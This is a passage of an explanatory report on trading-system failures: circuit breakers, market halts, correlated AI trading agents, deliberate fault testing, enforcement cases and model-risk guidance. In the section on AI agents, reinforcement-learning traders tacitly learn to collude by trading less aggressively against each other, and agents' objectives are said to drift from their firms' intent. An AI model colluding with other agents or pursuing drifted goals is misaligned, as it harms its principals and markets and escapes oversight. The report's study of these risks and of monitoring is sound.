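In January 2016, for example, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index fell by 5% and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On the fourth day, it reopened after the 5% halt and reached the 7% threshold within a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first and second American levels, so anybody still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

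Research on daily price limits, which ban trades beyond a set price but allow others, has produced conflicting results. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites a study of 439 shares in Taiwan that found a magnet effect at both the upper and the lower limit, and another that found one in South Korea. In American Treasury bond futures, however, prices tended to turn back before they reached the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the calming effect that regulators intend. These markets differ in who trades, how wide the limits are and whether the price can move again the same day, so there may be no general answer.

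*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares individual Nasdaq shares whose trading was paused with similar shares that kept trading. The pauses tended to break the price trend and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. Conditions may therefore not be normal when a pause ends, and a market maker may want to return with wider quotes and smaller orders.

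### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The times and closing figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

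The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. It consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from six large trading and investment firms. Its members and advisers knew the system well, but they were judging rules that they ran or traded under.

Independent evidence is more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses detailed trading records to compare changes in different groups of shares over the same period. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper therefore concludes that the halts were helpful overall.

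The evidence on the magnet effect is less clear. WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. The MIT review noted that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold. Both findings could be true, because when buyers withdraw, even a small amount of selling lowers the price a lot, so the fall speeds up although nobody is selling more aggressively.

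Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had hardly any time to see the market approach the threshold. The one on 16 March came after a single second, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. Only the halt on 18 March followed a slide during ordinary trading, which lasted about two hours. Four halts in one panic are a small sample, and nobody can observe the same days without them.

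The early halts had a simpler cause, a mismatch with the futures market. Before each of the first three, E-mini futures had fallen overnight by their 5% limit and could trade no lower, so prices could not reflect any further bad news until the shares opened. The CME later widened its overnight limit to 7%. It also now reopens its main share-index futures 10 minutes into a market-wide halt, which gives traders five minutes of futures prices before the first shares resume.

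### Errors and markets that a halt does not cover

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. South Korea has had more of these halts in 2026 than any other country. On 6 November its KOSPI index fell by more than 8%, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes from 9:03, two minutes after the index opened, stopping well-run trading systems along with all the others. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), although other outlets counted eleven. The reports attribute the fall to fears that American spending on AI data centres would slow after the US midterm elections, and none mentions a faulty program.

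A fall in just a few shares can also pull the index down by 8%. Two chipmakers, SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, make up more than half of the KOSPI's weight, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. The S&P 500's weight is spread more widely, so most shares could fall to zero on their own without triggering a market-wide halt.

The greater weakness in catching silent errors is that many of them hardly move the price. In the mispricing example, the firm loses £6,000 a second because its quotes are 0.3 pence too low. A 5% move in a 500-pence share is 25 pence, about 80 times as large, so no exchange's breaker would go off, however long the fault lasted. A breaker may also be faulty, as the NYSE price bands were in 2024.

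The Korean halt on 6 November covered derivatives as well as shares, but American funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading while Seoul is closed. Their prices may drift away from the value of their holdings, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026), which relays a report on an earlier halt in October. A program that prices such a fund from its holdings would use stale data, and a program that hedges the fund with Korean shares could not place the hedge. In the United States, Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues that the rules for shares and futures should also match before the market opens. Optiver, a market maker, trades both and would bear some of the cost of a mismatch.

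Cryptocurrency markets have no coordinated halts to interrupt a chain of forced sales. Dozens of exchanges trade the same coins around the clock, and many lend customers money to take larger positions. When a customer's collateral falls too low, the exchange's program closes the position at once. These forced sales push the price down, which leaves other customers with too little collateral and triggers more forced sales.

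This loop ran for hours on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. CoinGlass, a data company, counted about $19 billion of positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, the most it had recorded. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe that is meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at the prices on its own order book, so it closed the positions of customers whose collateral was sound at the prices on other exchanges. Binance later paid compensation.

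A halt would not necessarily have prevented the losses. A pause on one exchange would have left customers unable to add collateral or hedge there while prices kept falling on the others, and no authority could have halted all the exchanges at once. The episode supports coordinated halts mainly because a halt on a single exchange could have done so little.

### AI agents that react alike

Existing circuit breakers depend on traders usually disagreeing, so that a pause gives buyers time to appear. If many firms use AI agents that respond to the same news in the same way, there may be fewer buyers to wait for. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this concern in her speech of 30 June 2026, saying that agents with similar reactions could amplify a fall, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their firms intended. She asked whether markets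 need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported this as a plan being developed, but the speech only lists the guardrails as one of several questions that simulations could help to answer. Another is whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. The speech proposes no threshold, design or date for the guardrails.

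The simulations belong to a project with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June and gave no results. The results will concern decisions about which assets to hold, which are very different from quotes that change thousands of times a second.

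Nagaraj and Lee make the most developed theoretical argument for concern. In chapters before the one on monitoring, their paper considers a large group of agents built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that many firms adapt. A fault in that model reaches every firm at once, and adding more firms doesn't spread the risk.

To see why, suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious model fault on any day. If the faults are independent, an average of about 4.4 firms are affected on the worst 1% of days. With 1,000 firms the figure is about 19, so the affected share falls from 4.4% to 1.9%. If the fault is instead in a model that all the firms share, every firm is affected on those days, whether there are 100 or 1,000. For a given number of firms, the average number affected per day is the same whether the faults are independent or shared, so a regulator who looked only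 at the average would see no difference.

Agents can also act alike without sharing a fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, they may defer to one another's decisions. If they defer more under stress, they start to move together when that is most dangerous. Separating agents into groups limits how far a fault can spread, but doesn't help with a fault they all had from the start. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want regulators to limit dependence on any single model in advance, since a halt comes only after the agents have begun to trade on the fault. They do not establish how similar real firms' agents are.

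Trading firms can behave alike without sharing software. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how, in August 2007, one or more large quantitative funds had to sell shares quickly, which hurt unconnected funds that held similar positions. They also describe simulations in which reinforcement-learning traders learned to keep their profits high by trading less aggressively against one another, without being told to or being able to communicate. In their own simulation of two agents, the risk that both suffer a large loss together rose from 39.2% to 79.3% with crowding. The data are invented, so the result demonstrates a way to measure crowding rather than how much of it exists.

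*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of experimental market where human traders often produce price bubbles. The models, however, relied more than people do on the asset's underlying value, and large bubbles did not appear. That would make a market calmer in ordinary times. But the strategies the models wrote varied less than people's do, so if false news changed their estimates of the underlying value, they might well all sell together. The result is also a reason for caution about projects like Logos, because a simulated market of language models may behave quite differently from one that includes people.

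The same model can also behave differently in different firms, because each firm gives it different data, instructions and limits. Differences in timing help as well, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market when the agents no longer shared a schedule.

Another objection is that firms have not yet deployed AI agents in ways that threaten the whole financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said this on 1 April, but added that it could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this and cited its tests of herding, in which traders follow the same course and deepen a fall.

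A breaker aimed only at AI would also be hard to build. The exchange would need to know which orders came from an AI agent, but the distinction is unclear because most firms use machine learning for forecasts inside conventional programs. If the breaker stopped the agents that were buying as well as those that were selling, it could make the fall worse. Agents that learn from past data might also create a magnet effect at machine speed by learning to sell before the breaker tripped.

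South Korea already has something close to this, a "sidecar" that suspends program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in index futures while ordinary orders continue. On 7 July 2026 the exchange suspended program sell orders at 10:23 a.m., according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The index kept falling, and trading stopped across the whole market when the loss reached 8% by 1:51 p.m. The sidecar may have slowed the fall, but pausing only programs can't be expected to end a fall when people are selling too.

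## Testing changes and testing the alarms

Many silent errors come from changes the firm makes itself, such as new code, a retrained model or an edited setting. If the firm finds the error before it trades with the change, it loses only the time needed to fix it. An alarm that has never gone off may be broken, or there may have been no errors to catch, so the firm can test its alarms by creating errors on purpose where they can do no harm.

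### Checking what every server is running

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so two servers with the same hash almost certainly hold the same file. Before the market opens, each server can send the order gateway the hashes of its code, model, settings and instrument codes. The gateway compares them with an approved list and refuses orders from any server whose hashes don't match. This check would have blocked the server that Knight Capital's technician forgot to update.

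The gateway also needs a list of the servers that should report to it, because otherwise it can't detect one that sends nothing. It should repeat the check during the day, using what each server has loaded into memory. A program that started before the installation may still be running the old code even though the new file is on the disk.

Matching fingerprints show that every server has the approved version, but that version may be wrong. The firm can keep, say, 1,000 recorded inputs with their correct outputs, and check that every server reproduces those outputs before the market opens. The inputs should be raw market messages, because a test that starts from ready-made features skips the code that puts them in order. A model that receives features in the wrong order during live trading would then pass the test.

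A firm can also use recorded inputs to check models that it rents. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that relies on a supplier's language model to turn news into numbers. The supplier upgrades the model and the fund's returns change, but no component is broken and no alert goes off. Running the same set of past news stories through the model every morning would reveal the upgrade. Some language models give slightly different answers each time, so the firm would first have to measure the normal variation.

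### Replaying recorded markets

In a replay, the firm feeds a new version the messages from past trading days, with the original gaps between them, and compares the resulting orders with the current version's. The firm should first replay the current version. If the current version doesn't produce the same orders it sent on the day, the replay is inaccurate, perhaps because messages from two feeds arrive in a different order or because the program reads the computer's clock instead of the recorded time. Until staff fix this, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the new version or from the replay.

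Before they look at the results, staff should write down what they expect to change. If a new version is meant to quote differently only when the spread is wide, and it differs from the old version on 3,000 of 2 million quotes, they can check whether the spread was wide in all 3,000 cases, and they need to explain any exceptions.

It is also better to replay days chosen for events such as contract changes, share splits, shortened sessions and trading halts than days picked at random. The mapping error in the mispricing example followed a change of futures contract, which for share-index futures typically happens four times a year. If the firm replays 20 days picked at random from 250, it has a 71% chance of missing all four.

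A test can replay market data faster than it originally arrived. At ten times normal speed, a feed that averages 50,000 messages a second delivers 500,000, enough to create the backlog described earlier. EU and UK rules require firms to test that their algorithms work in stressed markets. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that some invented their stress scenarios, some replayed past episodes and some did both. Some firms quickly added each new episode to their tests, while others' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few kinds of market.

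In a replay, recorded prices can't react to the new version's orders. If the new version buys 10,000 shares, the replayed price doesn't rise. If it quotes slightly better prices than the old version, testers have to guess which orders would have been filled. Replays are good at finding coding errors, but these limits make them poor at forecasting profit.

### Running a new model without orders

Next, the new model can run in shadow mode, which means it runs on live data alongside the current model while the gateway discards the new model's orders. This tests parts of the system that a replay may leave out, such as the live data connections and the load on the servers.

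Shadow mode also makes the two models easier to compare. Both predict the same price moves, so much of their error is shared and cancels out in the comparison. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, comparing them moment by moment takes a twentieth as many predictions as testing them in separate periods.

But a model in shadow mode gets no fills, so the firm can't learn whether other traders would exploit its quotes. Its position also stays at zero unless the firm simulates one, so the code that adjusts quotes based on the position goes untested.

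### Releasing at small size and rolling back

The firm can answer those questions only by trading for real, but it can keep the amounts small. If it starts with ten of its 200 shares at a tenth of the normal size, the mispricing fault costs £30 a second instead of £6,000, and the £120,000 margin lasts 67 minutes instead of 20 seconds. However, small faults take longer to detect. If those ten shares receive 5% of the fills, or 2.5 a second, the CUSUM test needs more than four and a half minutes to collect the 690 fills that reveal a 0.2-tick fault, compared with 14 seconds at full scale.

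Choosing the ten shares at random lets staff compare the markouts of these shares with those of the other 190 on the same day. Staff are then less likely to mistake a volatile morning for a fault in the new model.

The firms in the FCA's review released algorithms slowly and in phases. The review lists sending small pilot trades and examining them closely among good practices. Many firms also fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had run for years elsewhere.

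Some faults appear only at full scale. Trading ten shares won't use up the firm's message limit or put much load on the hedging program, so the firm should expand in steps and wait at each one.

At every step the firm must be able to roll back to the previous version. When Knight Capital tried this, it spread the fault, because incoming orders still carried a flag that the old code misread. A realistic rollback test runs the new version for a while, then starts the old version with the new version's orders and saved positions still in place. If the new version saved a price in pounds and the old one reads it as pence, the test should show it. Staff should block new orders before starting a rollback, and the code, model, feature definitions and settings need to go back together.

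Putting every small edit through all these steps would take too long, so firms usually reserve the full process for "material" changes. The weakness is that a change wrongly classed as minor can skip some of the steps. Most firms in the FCA's review had clearly defined a material change, and some checked past changes for any that staff should have classed as material but hadn't. Some required a senior manager to approve every change.

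### Creating faults on purpose

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system built on language models in which 67 automatic checks had been running an empty program for months. An empty program can't fail, so all 67 passed every time. The problem was discovered only when a new check failed to detect a fault introduced deliberately to prove that the check worked.

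A trading firm can test its own alarms in the same way. It can freeze a feed by putting a small program between the exchange and the trading system that keeps the connection alive but repeats the last prices. It can flip a sign by multiplying the model's output by −1, so the model predicts a fall when it should predict a rise. It can shift the features by one place, so the model receives trading volume in place of the balance of buy and sell orders. It can also lose a fill by deleting one message from its internal stream while leaving the exchange's drop copy unchanged.

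The times in the table are illustrative limits for the market maker in the earlier examples. They cover detection only.

| Deliberate fault | Alarm expected | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One server runs the old version | Fingerprint mismatch | Before its first order |
| The whole feed freezes | No price changes in any of 200 shares | 0.5 s |
| One share's price freezes | Gap from the price on another exchange | 2 s |
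| Features shift by one place | Live features differ from recalculated ones | 2 s |
| One fill message is lost | Unmatched fill in the drop copy | 1.5 s |
| The model's output changes sign | Fall in markouts | 5 min |

The flipped sign takes the longest to detect. If the model normally predicts as many rises as falls, it still does after the flip, so a check on the pattern of outputs detects nothing. If the average markout drops from +0.1 tick to −0.1, as in the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm comes about 24 seconds after the flip. The first markout takes ten seconds to arrive, and collecting the 690 fills takes another 14. If the fills are correlated, the alarm takes more than three minutes. The firm can accept a five-minute delay because, at 50 fills a second, 500 shares a fill and a tick of 0.1 pence, the fault costs about £5 a second, or £1,500 in five minutes.

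When a test freezes the price of one share, the firm should start the freeze just before a recorded price move. Until the true price changes, the frozen price is still correct, so no comparison can expose the freeze.

If a frozen feed sets off only the loss limit, the test has failed even though trading stopped, because the feed check should have gone off first. The firm should also test the whole chain, from the bad message to the last cancelled order. Separate tests of each part can miss a fault between parts, such as an alarm that goes to the phone of someone who has left the firm. Naveed and colleagues found that none of the 94 sources in their review of machine-learning monitoring covered an entire production system.

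The firm can run most deliberate faults in a replay. To test the whole chain, it can use an exchange's test system, since the rules already require it to check that its algorithms work with each exchange's systems. It must remove every fault before real trading resumes. Knight Capital's loss in October 2011 began with test data left in use after a weekend exercise. One safe way to run these tests is to give each fault an expiry time and have the gateway reject real orders while any fault is active.

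### What to record

For each test, the firm should record when the fault began, when the alarm went off, when a person or program responded, and when the exchange confirmed that no orders remained. The first two times give the detection delay, and the first and last give the time to a full stop.

The firm should report percentiles of these delays, because an average can hide the slowest detections. If the firm detects 95 faults in 3 seconds each and five in 60 seconds each, the average is less than 6 seconds, well under the limit of 20. But in one case out of 20, the mispricing fault would run for a minute and cost £360,000. The median in this example is 3 seconds and the 99th percentile is 60 seconds.

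The detection-time figures should also include missed faults. If the firm leaves them out because they have no detection time, a monitor that misses every difficult fault will look very fast. When 3% of faults go undetected, the 99th percentile of detection time is "not detected".

The firm has to count false alarms over a long enough period of ordinary trading. In the earlier example, an automatic stop paid for itself if false stops occurred less than once every ten days. If false stops occur independently, about 30 trading days without one are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit.

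Staff may also dismiss a real alarm as false. Some firms the FCA reviewed rechecked a random sample of closed alerts in their surveillance for market abuse. Doing the same with alerts from a trading system would show how often staff close one they should have acted on.

### Sixty tests without a miss

If the monitors catch all 60 faults in a deliberate test, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the monitors miss less than about 5% of such faults, but it can't claim a much lower rate. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 60 in a row would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, which is just under the 5% at which statisticians usually rule a value out.

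| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an alarm catches every test error, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate. The approximation works well for more than about 30 tests. One miss in 60 tests raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The same arithmetic applies to detection delays. The slowest of 60 independent detections has a 95% chance of being at least as slow as the true 95th percentile. The firm would need about 300 tests for the same chance of reaching the 99th percentile.

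These figures assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the firm runs ten tests on each of six days, and the ten results on any one day always agree because the market and the server load are the same. The firm then has only six independent results, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%. Varying the day, the share, the time and the fault size makes the tests more informative. Varying the size is particularly important because a monitor that catches every 0.3-pence error may miss most errors of 0.03 pence.

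The figures also apply only to the kinds of fault tested. If the 60 tests cover four kinds of fault, with 15 tests each, the limit for any one kind is 18%. The overall limit of 4.9% holds only if real faults occur in the same proportions. If one real fault in five is of an untested kind, and the monitors miss all of those, the overall miss rate could be as high as 24%.

### Two slow errors that no fast alarm caught

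AXA Rosenberg, an American money manager, ran more than 600 client portfolios with a coding error that went unnoticed for about 26 months. This was not high-frequency trading, and the error was in ordinary code linking two parts of a quantitative model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes one part that estimated risks and another, called the Optimizer, that weighed them against expected returns to choose shares.

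In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code to connect it to the Optimizer. Some components sent results as decimals and others as percentages, but the code did not convert the decimals. A risk of 20%, sent as 0.20 and read as 0.20%, looks a hundred times too small. The Optimizer therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as those of an industry or country. Clients complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility, among other things.

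An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the next version of the risk model with the existing one. A similar comparison before the 2007 release might have revealed it. Staff might also have found it by making oil companies appear ten times as risky and checking whether the Optimizer bought fewer of their shares, as it should have.

The firm was slow to react because Barr Rosenberg, its co-founder and chairman, told the few employees who knew about the error to keep quiet and not to fix it until the new version came out. The firm corrected the American portfolios in September and the others by early November. The chief executive learned of the error only in November, and clients learned of it in April 2010. The SEC put the losses at about $217 million. Under a settlement, the firm repaid that sum plus a $25 million penalty, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg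 Units with Securities Fraud*. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted an industry ban without admitting or denying the findings.

Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted staff could see all of the model's code. A firm can make concealment harder by letting people outside the development team read the code and run the tests, and by sending every confirmed error to the risk function automatically.

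At Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion, people could change model parameters without authorisation. This wasn't a high-frequency case either. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports the SEC's claim that employees noticed the vulnerabilities four years before the firm dealt with them. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a claim that it had broken a whistleblower rule. It repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and did not admit or deny the allegations.

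A changed parameter can still be valid, so range checks and order limits may never flag it. Fingerprints would reveal the change within minutes if they covered the parameters as well as the code. People who can edit a parameter must not also be able to edit the approved list, or they could update both together.

### Failures that people found by reading the output

Wu's personal-assistant system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner by chat message. Wu examined 22 silent failures from eight weeks in spring 2026, each of which went unreported for a time while the automatic indicators showed nothing wrong. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks by the end, but people reading its messages found about 70% of the failures.

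The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu estimates that detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. At Knight Capital and Citigroup, by contrast, most of each incident took place after the first alarm.

In one program, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the program stored the error messages where the next step expected summaries of the owner's notes. A language model then turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. This failure would be especially dangerous in a trading system that reads news. A trading firm can test for it by giving its news model an error page instead of an article. The model should output no signal, not even a neutral score, because the firm would treat that score as information.

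In the 60-day failure, the computer's security settings blocked a backup and several of the tools used to investigate the failure. Those tools returned empty results that looked normal, so a monitor needs a separate result for "could not check". Citigroup's basket limit had a similar weakness when its price was missing.

Wu also found that the automatic checks could not have prevented any of the first 15 failures, although they might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards were much better at stopping repeats, blocking at least half of the same class of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. A trading firm should likewise add each real incident to its list of deliberate faults, but a longer list won't necessarily protect it against new kinds of failure.

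This is weak evidence about how often such failures occur elsewhere. It comes from one system with one human operator, who may have been unusually attentive. Wu selected failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were bound to do badly. The operator and an AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude, classified the failures without independent checking, and Claude also drafted the paper. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are not counted.

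A person can't read 50 fills a second but can closely check 30 randomly chosen trades a day. If a fault affects 1% of trades, a day's sample has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a five-day week's has a 78% chance. Sampling is far too slow for the mispriced quote, but fast compared with the 26 months at AXA Rosenberg. Wu also used a language model to criticise the previous day's messages. It found real faults, including two of its own, but also wrongly reported that a complete message had been cut off.

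### What supervisors expect

The EU standards and their UK version require trading firms to assess their own compliance every year. The FCA found that these self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018 but were uneven. Some left out whole requirements, such as those on outsourced technology and training for compliance staff. Some firms tested their algorithms without a written testing policy. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not properly understand how the algorithms had been developed.

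The best self-assessments involved outside auditors, who often recommended improvements that the firm then tracked. The review describes tests of algorithms in some detail, but not tests of the alarms. A firm could therefore follow all the good practice it describes and still have an alarm that fails to go off.

American bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve attached the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, to a cover letter known as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it as conditions change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

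A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered, including a neural network that forecasts prices, but not a language model that reads the news for the same trading desk. The guidance also excludes ordinary rule-based software, which would leave out an order router like Knight Capital's. A bank should use its own risk management to decide on suitable controls for anything excluded.

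The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't cover independent trading firms. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, says that even a bank the guidance covers will face no supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

Regulators have since started to address the AI that the guidance left out. In October, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks how they monitor AI agents and could shut them down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026),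 the framework creates no new requirements but covers whether a bank tests its controls, keeps enough records to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and can suspend the system or reverse harmful actions.
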